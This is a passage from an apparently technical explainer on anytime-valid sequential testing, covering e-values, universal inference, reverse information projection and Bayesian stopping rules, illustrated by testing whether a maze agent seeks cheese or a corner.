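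E-processes are also more general than likelihood ratios. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* shows that every sequential test whose probability of ever falsely rejecting is at most alpha can be expressed as rejecting when some e-process reaches 1/alpha. The proof constructs an e-process that stays at 0 until the test rejects and then equals 1/alpha. It reproduces the test's decision but doesn't show how close the test came to rejecting.

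An ordinary p-value is valid only for the stopping time it was calculated for, but an anytime-valid p-value can be calculated as 1 divided by the highest value the e-process has reached so far. This p-value can never rise, even if later episodes lower the e-process. If cheese leads by three and the counts then draw level, the e-process returns to 1 but the anytime-valid p-value stays at 1/12.7 = 0.079. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* compares this to judging a company by the most money it ever had.

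The peak is enough to reject at a fixed alpha, because Ville's inequality covers every moment of the run. But the peak is not an e-value. A corner-seeker's highest lead is d with probability (4/7) × (3/7)^d, and the ratio at that lead is (7/3)^d. Each possible lead therefore contributes 4/7 to the average peak, and since there is no highest possible lead, the average is infinite. A second team continuing the experiment can multiply the current value by the ratios from its own episodes, but it can't use the peak as its starting value.

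A statistic can be an e-value at every fixed number of episodes without being an e-process. Suppose the statistic equals 20 if the ordinary 5 per cent test rejects the corner goal after n episodes, and 0 otherwise. If the agent does seek the corner, the expected value at each fixed n is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1. But suppose an investigator tests after every episode and stops at the first rejection, or after 20 episodes if there is none. The probability of a rejection is then 0.112, so the expected value at the stopping time is 20 × 0.112 ≈ 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-process.

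Polson and colleagues describe a less obvious case from data compression, a method that fits the alternative to the whole record and divides by a constant to correct for the fitting. Because the constant depends on the total number of observations, the results for different totals generally don't form an e-process. Methods that predict each observation from the earlier ones do form one, which is why the plug-in bet uses only past episodes.

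### Choosing alpha after seeing the data

The guarantee in classical testing holds only for an alpha fixed in advance. If the ratio reaches 161, far above the required 20, an investigator using classical testing still can't claim a rejection at alpha = 1/161 or use the result for a riskier decision than originally planned.

Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, replaces error rates with losses. Imagine that a health authority has tested a vaccine. It can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population, and if the vaccine doesn't work the losses are 20, 100 and 500. The authority wants an expected loss of at most 1 if the vaccine doesn't work. With a single option and a loss of 20, it can achieve this by acting when the p-value is at most 1/20. The natural extension is to take the most drastic option whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. But the expected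 loss is then:

(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

This is 2.6 times the permitted amount, even though the authority fixed all the options in advance. The result can be worse if the data also influence which option comes up for discussion. In another of Grünwald's examples, it is 3 times the permitted amount, and it can grow without limit as the number of options increases.

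The corresponding rule for an e-value is to take the most drastic option whose loss is no larger than the e-value. Since the e-value's expected value is at most 1, the expected loss is also at most 1. This bound holds for any number of options, whoever chose them, provided the investigator chose the e-value itself before seeing the data. If the loss from wrongly rejecting the corner goal is 20 for a closed trial of the agent, 100 for use inside the company and 500 for public release, the investigator needs leads of four, six and eight respectively.

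The guarantee limits the average loss, not the error rate for one particular claim. Suppose an investigator runs a single episode and announces a rejection at alpha = 3/7 (about 0.43) if the agent takes the cheese exit, as 30 per cent of corner-seekers do. If the loss from a false claim is 1/alpha, the average loss for corner-seekers is 0.3 × 7/3 = 0.7, which is within the limit of 1 even though every claim made about them is false. Koning accepts this consequence and proposes reading an e-value of e as a rejection at level 1/e. By this standard an e-value of 3 is weak evidence, whereas some older rules of thumb treat it as similar to a p-value of 0.05.

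### The cost in power

An investigator who will certainly run exactly ten episodes and look at the results once should use the ordinary test. It rejects the corner goal at six cheese choices, where the likelihood ratio is 5.44, because it uses the exact distribution of the count after ten episodes. A test based on Ville's inequality requires a ratio of 20, because the inequality uses only the ratio's expected value and holds at every stopping time. The gap is wider in longer tests. After 20 episodes, the ordinary test rejects at a ratio of 1.

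The table compares the rules at the fork:

| Rule for rejecting the corner goal | False rejections | Cheese-seekers for which it rejects | Average episodes with a cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more cheese choices in ten episodes | 4.7% | 85% | 10 |
| Ratio reaches 20 within 10 episodes | 2.4% | 70% | 7.5 |
| Ratio reaches 20 within 16 episodes | 2.9% | 87% | 8.9 |
| Ratio reaches 20, no maximum | 3.4% | 100% | 10 |

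With the same maximum of ten episodes as the fixed test, the e-process misses twice as many cheese-seekers. With a maximum of 16, it misses slightly fewer than the fixed test and takes fewer episodes on average. The extra episodes are used in tests of corner-seekers, which nearly always run to the maximum.

The investigator can recover some of the lost power with one last test. Brannath and Fischer show that this test can have a false-rejection probability of up to alpha times the current e-value. Suppose cheese leads by two, which gives an e-value of 5.44, and there is time for only three more episodes. With alpha at 0.05, the limit is 0.05 × 5.44 = 0.27. A corner-seeker takes the cheese exit at least twice in three episodes with probability 0.216, which is below the limit, so the investigator can commit to rejecting the corner-seeking hypothesis if that happens. A cheese-seeker does it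 78 per cent of the time. With the ordinary ratio, rejection would require cheese in both of the next two episodes, which happens only 49 per cent of the time with a cheese-seeker.

The last test gives up flexibility. It is equivalent to a ticket that pays 3.67 for success and nothing otherwise, so a failure reduces the e-process to zero, and no later episode can raise it again. Brannath and Fischer consider this a general trade-off, since a test that uses all of alpha leaves nothing to continue with.

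### Which goal should be the null

Ville's inequality limits how often the investigator rejects a true null, but not how often the investigator fails to reject a false one. The null should therefore be the goal that would be worst to rule out by mistake. Someone who fears releasing a corner-seeker should use the corner goal as the null and release the agent only after rejecting that null.

Suppose an investigator instead makes the cheese goal the null, tests it for up to ten episodes, and releases the agent unless the test rejects. By symmetry, the test misses 30 per cent of corner-seekers, and the investigator releases them. With the corner goal as the null, the investigator releases only 2.4 per cent of corner-seekers but also holds back 30 per cent of cheese-seekers after ten episodes, though the investigator can run more episodes with those agents.

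The choice of null also determines what happens if the investigation is poor. An investigator who runs no episodes, or runs them all in mazes where both goals lead to the same behaviour, will not reject the null. Every agent then passes if the null is the cheese goal, and none passes if it is the corner goal. Making the dangerous corner goal the null therefore gives whoever wants to release the agent a reason to design informative episodes.

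Sometimes the serious mistake is wrongly rejecting the cheese goal, for example if that would mean scrapping a useful agent. If both mistakes are serious, the investigator can run two e-processes, one against each goal. At the fork, the second is the reciprocal of the first, so this amounts to Wald's test with boundaries at 20 and 1/20. If the ratio never leaves that range, the investigator should report that neither goal was rejected.

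Failing to reject a goal doesn't establish it, because the investigator may have stopped too early or bet on the wrong alternative. If an agent takes each exit 25 times in 50 episodes, the ratio for 0.7 is 1, although a corner-seeker would take the cheese exit that often only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Koning warns that even a very small e-value may not support the null. If an investigator bets everything on cheese, the e-value is zero after the first corner choice, even if the agent takes the cheese exit in the other nine of ten episodes. For two simple goals, a small likelihood ratio does count against the alternative, but only because its reciprocal is an e-value with that alternative as the null. When the corner leads by four, the investigator can reject the cheese goal at the 5 per cent level, but the agent might still be seeking the water bottle rather than the corner.

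## Goals with unknown competence or rationality

The calculations at the two-exit fork assumed that a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit 30 per cent of the time, but in practice the investigator doesn't know this figure. The hypothesis that the agent seeks the corner covers both an agent that almost never goes the wrong way and one that does so nearly half the time. It is a composite hypothesis, with different action probabilities for each level of competence. Statisticians call competence a *nuisance parameter* because the investigator isn't interested in its value but the test depends on it.

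Under the Boltzmann rule, a corner-seeker with rationality β takes the cheese exit with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)). This is 0.12 at β = 2, 0.3 at β = 0.847 and 0.45 at β = 0.2. At β = 0 it is 0.5 for every goal. If β is unknown, the corner goal is therefore consistent with any cheese-exit probability up to 0.5, and the cheese goal with any probability from 0.5 upwards.

An e-process against the corner goal must be valid for every level of competence that the null allows. The running ratio with multipliers of 7/3 and 3/7 is not. If a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit 40 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 7/3 + 0.6 × 3/7 = 1.19, so the ratio's expected value rises although the null is true. These are the results for a test with no maximum length that rejects at a ratio of 20:

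| Corner-seeker's β | Probability of the cheese exit | Average multiplier | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.4% |
| 0.847 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 0.405 | 0.4 | 1.19 | 19.8% |
| 0.201 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 44.8% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 100% |

The test protects corner-seekers that are at least as competent as the investigator assumed, but not clumsier ones.

### Fitting the unknown probabilities to the record

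One remedy is to estimate the unknown probabilities from the record, but this is safe only if they belong to the null hypothesis. Fitting the null reduces the evidence against it, while fitting the alternative inflates that evidence.

Suppose the investigator still assumes that a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit 30 per cent of the time, but replaces the fixed alternative of 0.7 with whatever rate best fits the record. After one episode, the best-fitting rate gives a probability of 1 to whatever the agent did. The ratio of that probability to the corner-seeker's is 1/0.3 after a cheese choice and 1/0.7 after a corner choice, so its average for a corner-seeker is 0.3/0.3 + 0.7/0.7 = 2. The ratio is therefore not an e-value, because an e-value's average under the null hypothesis, here that the agent is a corner-seeker, can't exceed 1. The average rises to 2.5 after two episodes and 2.89 after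 three, whatever probability the null assigns to the cheese exit. These averages are the correction constants in the data-compression method that Polson and colleagues describe.

They also simulated the effect on false rejections. The null was a fair coin, and each of 10,000 runs stopped when the ratio reached 20 or after 500 tosses. The test falsely rejected the null in 4.2 per cent of runs with a fixed alternative of 0.65, and in 22.5 per cent with an alternative fitted to the same tosses. In a long record, the logarithm of the fitted ratio is about Z²/2, so the ratio reaches 20 when Z is 2.45 or more in either direction. More tosses would have raised the fitted alternative's rate of false rejections, because Z eventually passes any fixed threshold by the law of the iterated logarithm.

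The null in this simulation was a single probability, so the result shows only the harm of fitting the alternative. A plug-in bet avoids that harm by using only earlier episodes, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown competence in the null.

### Universal inference

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Universal Inference*, present a method that works for almost any composite null. In its simplest form it has four steps:

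1. Split the record into two parts.
2. Estimate the agent's action probabilities from the first part, without assuming the null.
3. Calculate the probability of the second part under that estimate, and divide it by the highest probability that any distribution in the null gives to the second part.
4. Reject the null if the ratio is at least 1/alpha.

Suppose the null is the corner goal with any cheese-exit probability up to 0.5. The agent takes the cheese exit 14 times in the first 20 episodes, which gives an estimated probability of 0.7, and 16 times in the next 20. Among the corner-seekers the null allows, one that picks at random fits the second 20 episodes best. Each cheese choice in those episodes therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each corner choice multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1.4^16 × 0.6^4 = 28.2, and the investigator rejects the corner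 goal. With 15 cheese choices, the ratio would have been 12.1.

The method is valid for much the same reason as Tartakovsky's test of composite goals, which also divides by the best fit within the null. The investigator fixes the estimate in the numerator before looking at the second part. If the agent is a corner-seeker, the ratio would therefore have an expected value of 1 with the agent's true probabilities in the denominator. Using the best fit instead cannot raise the ratio, whatever the agent's competence.

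Splitting the record uses half of it for estimation. A sequential version replaces the split with a plug-in bet in the numerator and refits the denominator to the whole record after every episode. For each level of competence, the ratio never exceeds a corresponding test martingale, so the ratio is an e-process.

The method can also use mazes that don't distinguish the goals. Suppose one exit leads to a corner with cheese in it and the other to a dead end. Cheese-seekers and corner-seekers of equal competence behave identically there, so these mazes help identify the goal only when competence is unknown, by providing evidence of how competent the agent is. Say the agent takes the rewarding exit in 70 of 100 such mazes, then takes the cheese exit four times in a row at the ordinary fork. A corner-seeker would have to be fairly competent to produce the first result and fairly incompetent to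 produce the second. The corner-seeker that best fits both results takes the exit for its goal 70/104 = 67 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a cheese-seeker with a rate of 0.7, chosen in advance, to this corner-seeker is 24.8, enough to reject the corner goal. Without the 100 earlier mazes, the four cheese choices give a ratio of only 1.4^4 = 3.8.

This gain depends on the agent being equally competent in both kinds of maze. If a corner-seeker becomes confused when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place, the test might falsely reject the corner goal.

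### Reverse information projection

In *Safe Testing* (2024), Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen look for the fastest-growing e-value that is valid for the whole null. Their construction, the *reverse information projection*, starts from the investigator's chosen alternative Q. The investigator then finds the distribution P* with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q among all the null distributions and their mixtures. The e-value for outcome x is q(x)/p*(x).

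At the fork, with Q set at 0.7 and a null of up to 0.5, the nearest corner-seeker takes the cheese exit half the time. The ticket pays 1.4 for cheese and 0.6 for the corner. For a corner-seeker that takes the cheese exit with probability p, its average payment is:

1.4p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.8p

This is at most 1 whenever p is at most 0.5.

The general proof is also short. Take any distribution P in the null and mix a small share of it into P*. Since P* is already the nearest distribution to Q, the mixture can't be any nearer. As the share of P grows from zero, the divergence changes at a rate of:

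1 − Σ p(x) × q(x)/p*(x)

This rate can't be negative, so the sum is at most 1. The sum is also the ticket's average payment when P is true, so the ticket is valid for every P in the null. Polson and colleagues cite a proof by Larsson and colleagues that a ticket that is optimal in the same sense exists for every null.

For the same alternative, universal inference never gives a larger ratio than the projection, because it divides by the record's highest probability under any distribution in the null, which is at least as high as its probability under any mixture of those distributions. At the fork, the two methods reject at the same episode, because the ratio can reach 20 only if the agent has chosen cheese much more often than the corner, and the best-fitting corner-seeker is then always the one that picks at random.

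The projection is harder to compute. It can also depend on the number of episodes, and then the ratios for successive records may not form an e-process. Projecting one episode at a time and multiplying the resulting ratios avoids this problem. The product remains valid even if the agent's competence changes between episodes, since each ratio has an expected value of at most 1 at every competence level the null hypothesis permits. But because the product allows for such changes, competence in the 100 mazes with cheese in the corner doesn't count as evidence that the agent was competent at the fork.

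### The price of not knowing competence

The projection also gives the cost of a composite null, because the growth rate is now the divergence from Q to the nearest distribution in the null. With a cheese-seeker at the fork, it falls from 0.339 nats per episode to:

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082

Ignoring overshoot, the e-process reaches 20 after about 36 episodes instead of 9. The investigator can shorten the test by assuming that a corner-seeker has some minimum competence:

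| Highest cheese-exit probability allowed for a corner-seeker | Minimum β | Payment for cheese | Payment for corner | Growth in nats per episode | Episodes to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.386 | 3.5 | 0.375 | 0.583 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.847 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 0.339 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.405 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.184 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 0.201 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 0.127 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.082 | 36 |

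When the test assumes no minimum competence, the lead of cheese choices over corner choices no longer determines the e-value. One corner choice cancels about one and a half cheese choices, and an unbroken run needs nine cheese choices, instead of four, to reach an e-value of 20. Seven cheese choices in ten episodes give an e-value of 2.3, compared with 29.6 when competence is known.

The extra episodes keep the test from falsely rejecting very clumsy corner-seekers, which may be rare. If a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit 30 per cent of the time, the test now falsely rejects it in fewer than one run in 10,000, far below the permitted 5 per cent. Averaging the null over plausible levels of competence, as Bayesian methods do, would take fewer episodes but would limit false rejections only on average across corner-seekers.

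Fixed-sample tests also lose power when the agent's competence is unknown. If the cheese-exit probability may be anything up to 0.5, a test after ten episodes must require nine cheese choices instead of six to keep false rejections within 5 per cent. It then rejects the corner goal for 15 per cent of cheese-seekers, down from 85 per cent.

In effect, rejecting the corner goal at every level of competence requires showing that the agent takes the cheese exit more than half the time. The length of the test therefore also depends on the cheese-seeker's competence. If it takes the cheese exit only 55 per cent of the time, the growth rate is 0.005 nats per episode even with the best possible bet, and reaching the threshold of 20 takes about 600 episodes.

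### E-values from regret

Universal inference and the projection both require the action probabilities implied by each level of competence. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) builds e-values from payoffs instead. It studies games that the same players repeat many times, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the players are in equilibrium, meaning no player could raise its expected payoff by switching to another action while the others carry on as before.

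For each player and each action it could switch to, they calculate after every round:

X = payoff of the action taken − payoff the other action would have earned

They then multiply a running product by 1 − λX, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, X is at least zero on average, so the factor is at most 1 on average and the product is an e-process. The calculation requires the payoff of every available action, but not a formula for how often the agent chooses each one.

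We can treat the maze agent as the only player. Under the corner goal, the corner exit is worth 1 and the cheese exit is worth 0. X compares each choice with always taking the corner exit, so it is 0 after a corner choice and −1 after a cheese choice. With λ = 1, each cheese choice doubles the product and each corner choice leaves it unchanged, so the test rejects at the fifth cheese choice, when the product reaches 32. A corner-seeker that takes the cheese exit 30 per cent of the time is certain to be rejected eventually, after 17 episodes on average.

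The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, since an agent that often takes the worse exit isn't making the best response to its payoffs. But the investigator would be wrong to conclude that the agent doesn't seek the corner, because the null hypothesis is that the agent both has this goal and pursues it perfectly.

To allow for approximate equilibrium, Gauthier and colleagues add a constant ε to X. Under the new null, no switch would raise the expected payoff by more than ε, so at the fork a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit with probability at most ε. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the factors are 1.4 for cheese and 0.6 for the corner, the same as in the projection. In general, a nonzero ε also limits the stake λ. If the action taken can beat the other one by a full point, λ can be at most 1/(1 + ε), because a larger stake could make the factor negative.

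The allowance is still an assumption about competence, but it limits the average loss rather than specifying the pattern of errors. An agent could err often when the exits are almost equally good and rarely when one is much better, and still stay within a small allowance. The allowance therefore suits agents whose choices vary with distance, like the one Mini and colleagues examined. But the investigator has to know what reward the agent would have received at the exits it didn't take. This is easy to calculate in a simulated maze, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that other settings may require a model of the environment.

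#### How long detection takes

Tiny violations of equilibrium could take arbitrarily long to detect, so the bounds on detection time assume that some switch would raise the expected payoff by at least η. If the investigator knows η and chooses λ accordingly, the expected time to reach a threshold b is at most:

9 × (ln b + ln(1 + η)) / η²

If η is unknown, the investigator can spread the initial money evenly over all stakes from 0 to 1. The bound is then:

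12 × (ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5) / η²

With several players, b is the total number of actions available to them divided by alpha.

These bounds are a better guide to how the time scales than to how long a given test will take. For a cheese-seeker at the fork, with no allowance and a threshold of 20, η is 0.7 and the bounds are 65 and 126 episodes, but the test with evenly spread stakes rejects at the seventh cheese choice, after ten episodes on average. The dependence on η² is more informative. An allowance of 0.5 reduces the margin from 0.7 to 0.2, which multiplies 1/η² by about 12.

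The stake, λ, also affects detection time and the false alarm rate. If the investigator knows only that the margin is at least η, the safest choice is λ = η. Gauthier and colleagues found this too cautious in a two-player game with two actions each. With a margin of 0.1, the fastest growth would have required a stake of 1.67, above the permitted maximum, and the average detection time fell steadily as they raised λ from 0.05 to 0.4. False alarms rose from 1.0 to 15.3 per cent of 300 simulated runs, but stayed within the 20 per cent limit set by alpha.

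When agents interact, a test may reject its hypothesis about one agent because of another agent's behavior. In a simulation of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, five played rock too often and the other 15 chose at random. The test mostly flagged the 15, because they could have earned more by playing paper. An investigator who took the rejections as evidence of changed goals would have suspected the wrong players.

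#### Tests of a stated policy

In games where actions change the situation, as moves in a maze do, checking for equilibrium would require the payoffs of whole courses of action that the agent didn't take. Gauthier and colleagues consider this intractable and test instead whether an agent follows a stated policy. They use the running likelihood ratio of an alternative policy to the stated one, with action probabilities that depend on the current state. If the agent follows the alternative, the expected detection time is at most:

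(ln b + C) / (average divergence per action)

Here C is the largest absolute log ratio that a single action can produce, and the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. The bound assumes that the starting state is drawn from these long-run frequencies. At the fork, the bound gives (3.00 + 0.85)/0.339 = 11.3 episodes, close to the true average of ten.

The first experiment with this test used a soccer game on a five-by-four grid. The stated policy was the attacker's equilibrium strategy, but the attacker actually mixed in a timid policy that moved towards the goal 90 per cent less often and retreated or waited instead. As the share of the timid policy fell from 50 to 5 per cent, the detection time rose in inverse proportion to the square of the share, as the theory predicts. The researchers fitted the predicted curve to the result at 50 per cent, so the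 comparison supports the curve's shape but not its absolute level.

They also had to modify the equilibrium strategy before testing it, because it gave many actions a probability of zero and one such action would have made the ratio infinite. They mixed in 5 per cent random play, which gave each of the five actions a probability of at least 1 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is an assumption about competence, and it determines how strongly a single slip counts against the attacker.

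In the second experiment, three predators hunted prey on a ten-by-ten grid. One predator's stated policy was to move at random, but it mixed random moves with chasing. The monitor wasn't given the share of chasing, so it used a mixture of five possible shares between 0.1 and 0.9. Detection times again followed the inverse square of the true share. In one sample run with a share of 0.6, the ratio reached 30 after eight moves and dropped to 8 one move later. An investigator with a rejection threshold of 20 could stop at the peak.

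In both experiments, the null hypothesis was a single policy with known probabilities. Only the second experiment's alternative hypothesis had an unknown degree of chasing. Neither experiment tested a null with unknown competence, which is the harder problem for a maze investigator.

### Does the agent maximise anything?

The investigator can also test whether any goal at all explains the agent's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies a test from economics to radar systems that adapt to their targets. The test requires choices made under varying prices and a limited budget. The choices all fit some utility function that always assigns more utility to having more of something if and only if they reveal no contradictory cycle of preferences (*Afriat's theorem*).

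For example, suppose an agent has ten steps to collect cheese and water. In the first maze, a piece of cheese takes one step and a bottle of water takes two, and the agent collects two pieces of cheese and four bottles. In the second maze, cheese takes two steps and water takes one, and the agent collects four pieces of cheese and two bottles. The agent could have gathered the second collection in the first maze in only eight steps, so its choice there reveals that it prefers the first collection. It could also have gathered the first collection in the second maze in eight steps, so its choice there reveals the opposite preference. No utility function of this kind explains both choices.

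The theorem assumes that the investigator sees the choices exactly. Krishnamurthy extends the test to choices observed with noise from a known distribution. The investigator calculates the smallest correction that would remove all contradictions, then simulates the noise many times and records the largest apparent contradiction each simulation could produce. If the agent maximises some utility, the actual noise explains all the contradictions, so the smallest correction can't exceed that noise's maximum. Rejecting utility maximisation when the correction is in the top 5 per cent of the simulated maxima therefore wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of utility maximisers. This guarantee covers a single test of a fixed batch, so repeating the test as data arrive would inflate the error rate.

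The noise represents measurement error rather than mistakes by the agent. An investigator who wants to treat those mistakes as noise has to assume how large they are. A few mistakes can make a whole record fail, so Krishnamurthy also describes the Houtman–Maks and Afriat indices, which measure how close a record comes to consistency but have no error rates. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, which is one half in the example. The Afriat index is the share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear, here 0.8.

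Passing the test doesn't identify a goal, because many utility functions explain any consistent record. With only one kind of item to collect, every record passes. The test is useful for detecting agents whose choices don't fit any single goal, but it needs richer choices than a fork with two exits.

### Preferences and arbitrary irrationality

All these methods assume a limit on how badly an agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, prove that without any such limit, an investigator can't identify an agent's preferences from its behaviour. They separate an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Observing the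 agent for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the investigator knows the policy completely.

The simplest example at the fork is a negative β. A corner-seeker with β = −0.847 tends to choose what is worse for its goal, so it takes the cheese exit 70 per cent of the time. A cheese-seeker with β = 0.847 takes it equally often, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses stays at 1 however long the test runs. A third explanation is that the agent has no goal, only a fixed habit of taking the cheese exit 70 per cent of the time.

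Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude such explanations, even though they seem contrived. A perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does is about as simple to describe as its policy, and so is a perfectly anti-rational agent that wants the opposite. The true combination of preferences and biases may well be more complicated than either.

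An investigator can respond by restricting which planners the test allows. Requiring β to be at least zero excludes the anti-rational corner-seeker and makes the corner goal testable in about 36 episodes. Requiring more competence shortens the test. The data from the fork can't confirm these restrictions, so the investigator has to defend them on other grounds, such as the agent's performance in training or on other tasks.

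Even the assumption that β ≥ 0 excludes some agents with false beliefs, as well as agents that tend to choose against their own goals. For example, a corner-seeker may wrongly believe that the cheese exit leads to the corner. It then takes that exit most of the time, which is sensible given its belief, and the test rejects its true goal. Varying the layout makes one fixed mistake of this kind less likely to explain the whole record, but it can't exclude a planner that makes a different mistake in every maze.

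An investigator can run a separate e-process for each level of competence and leave readers to judge which levels are plausible. Suppose the agent takes the cheese exit in 14 of 20 episodes, and the investigator bets on a rate of 70 per cent throughout. The e-value is 879 against a corner-seeker that takes the cheese exit 30 per cent of the time, 39.5 against one that does so 40 per cent of the time, and 12.8 at 45 per cent. It passes 20 for every rate below about 43 per cent. The investigator can therefore reject the corner goal for any agent with β of at least 0.29, and report that less competent corner-seekers remain possible. Testing all the levels at once requires no stricter threshold, because a corner-seeker with constant competence has only one true level, and the e-process for that level reaches 20 with probability at most 5 per cent.

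## Bayesian stopping rules

Before the first episode, a Bayesian investigator gives every goal and every level of competence a *prior* probability based on how plausible it seems. Bayes' rule then combines these priors with the record to give the *posterior* probability that the agent has each goal.

The simplest Bayesian stopping rule is to stop when one goal's posterior passes a threshold. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

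posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If competence is known and both goals start with equal priors, the posterior odds at the fork equal the likelihood ratio. A 95 per cent threshold requires odds of 19 to 1, which again takes a lead of four and gives a posterior of 0.967. The rule is then the same as Wald's test, and with more than two goals it becomes the posterior-weight test.

Unequal priors move the boundaries. Suppose cheese has a prior of 0.1, so its prior odds are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio must reach 9 × 19 = 171. A lead of six gives only 161 and a posterior of 0.947, so the investigator needs a lead of seven. By contrast, a single corner choice raises the probability of the corner goal from 0.9 to 0.955 and ends the test. As with the posterior-weight test, only the average error rate stays within 5 per cent. The rule misclassifies 43 per cent of cheese-seekers and 0.15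 per cent of corner-seekers.

### When another episode is not worth its cost

A threshold of 95 per cent is only a convention. The other Bayesian rule is based on the losses assigned to a wrong verdict and to running an episode. The investigator stops when the expected value of another episode falls below the loss from running it. If a wrong verdict is as bad as running 100 episodes and the leading goal has a posterior of 0.9, stopping now has an expected loss equivalent to ten episodes. The investigator should continue only if the extra episodes would reduce that expected loss by more than the number of episodes run.

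The value of another episode includes the chance to run more episodes after it. If cheese leads by one, the next choice either raises the lead to two or reduces it to zero. Neither result makes the corner the better verdict, so the episode has no value if it is the last. An investigator who looked only one episode ahead would stop at a lead of one, with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

With equal priors and equal losses, the best rule at the fork is to wait for a fixed lead in either direction. The investigator chooses the lead that minimises the loss from a wrong verdict times the error rate, plus the average number of episodes:

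| Loss from a wrong verdict, in episodes | Best lead | Error rate | Average episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 36 | 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 |
| 36 to 73 | 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 |
| 73 to 152 | 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 152 to 330 | 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 |
| 330 to 740 | 6 | 0.6% | 14.8 |

The two errors can also have different losses. If the loss is 1,000 episodes for releasing a corner-seeker and 100 for scrapping a cheese-seeker, the investigator should accept cheese at a lead of seven and the corner at a lead of four.

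The two rules stop at very different times at the weaker fork, where the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Reaching a posterior of 95 per cent takes 136 episodes on average. But if a wrong verdict is as bad as running 100 more episodes, guessing without any data has an expected loss of only 50 episodes. The rule that minimises expected loss therefore stops at a lead of two, after about four episodes on average, with a 40 per cent chance of error. If an investigator finds that error rate unacceptable, the loss they assigned to a wrong verdict is probably too low.

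### Goal inference while the agent is still moving

The same updating works after each action. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, developed a method that could let a machine help someone whose plan is failing. Instead of using the Boltzmann rule, they model an agent that plans only a limited way ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. The algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observation, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the observation well. A goal's share of the total weight approximates its posterior probability.

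In one maze, an agent seeking a blue gem has to turn back for a second key. After the agent turned back, a Boltzmann model still assigned a high probability to the yellow gem, because it treats undoing a move as ordinary noise. The planning model's inferred goal changed to the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that after three quarters of the agent's actions, the true goal ranked first in 74 per cent of the gem mazes and in 87 per cent of the runs in a computer-intrusion task with 20 possible goals. Because these figures are taken at a fixed share of the actions, they don't measure how often a verdict would be wrong if the run stopped as soon as one goal reached a posterior probability of 95 per cent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose no such stopping rule and give no bound on its errors. The posterior's accuracy also depends on the behaviour model. In a block-stacking task, accuracy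 fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agents planned with a cruder method than the model assumed.

### Three meanings of "handles optional stopping"

Many Bayesians say that their methods handle optional stopping. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, found that different authors mean three different things by this:

1. The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule.
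2. Posterior odds stay *calibrated*, so odds of 10 to 1 are right ten times for every time they are wrong, provided that goals occur as often as the prior says.
3. The probability of a false rejection stays below alpha for every agent that has the rejected goal.

A method can satisfy the first two and fail the third.

### The likelihood principle

Suppose the agent takes the cheese exit seven times in ten episodes. If the investigator planned to run ten episodes, the p-value is 0.011. If the plan was to stop at a lead of four in either direction, and cheese first led by four at episode ten, the p-value is the probability that a corner-seeker ends the test with cheese ahead, which is 0.033. The posterior is 0.967 under both plans. Once the record is given, the decision to stop doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so the stopping rule multiplies the probability of the record by 1 under both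 goals and leaves the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged.

In 1963, Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded that researchers may properly collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven", or until they run out of time, money or patience. They relied on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that two sets of data carry the same evidence about a hypothesis if their likelihoods are proportional, so outcomes that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant.

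*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives an example that shows the appeal of the principle. Researchers test a treatment on 50 patients, as planned, and tell their boss that the result is promising. The boss orders a trial on 30 more, then hears that the p-value was 0.1 and cancels the order. The data are the same as under the original plan, but the p-value is no longer valid, because a different result would have led the researchers to test 80 patients. To calculate a valid p-value, they would have to know what their boss would have done in situations that didn't occur.

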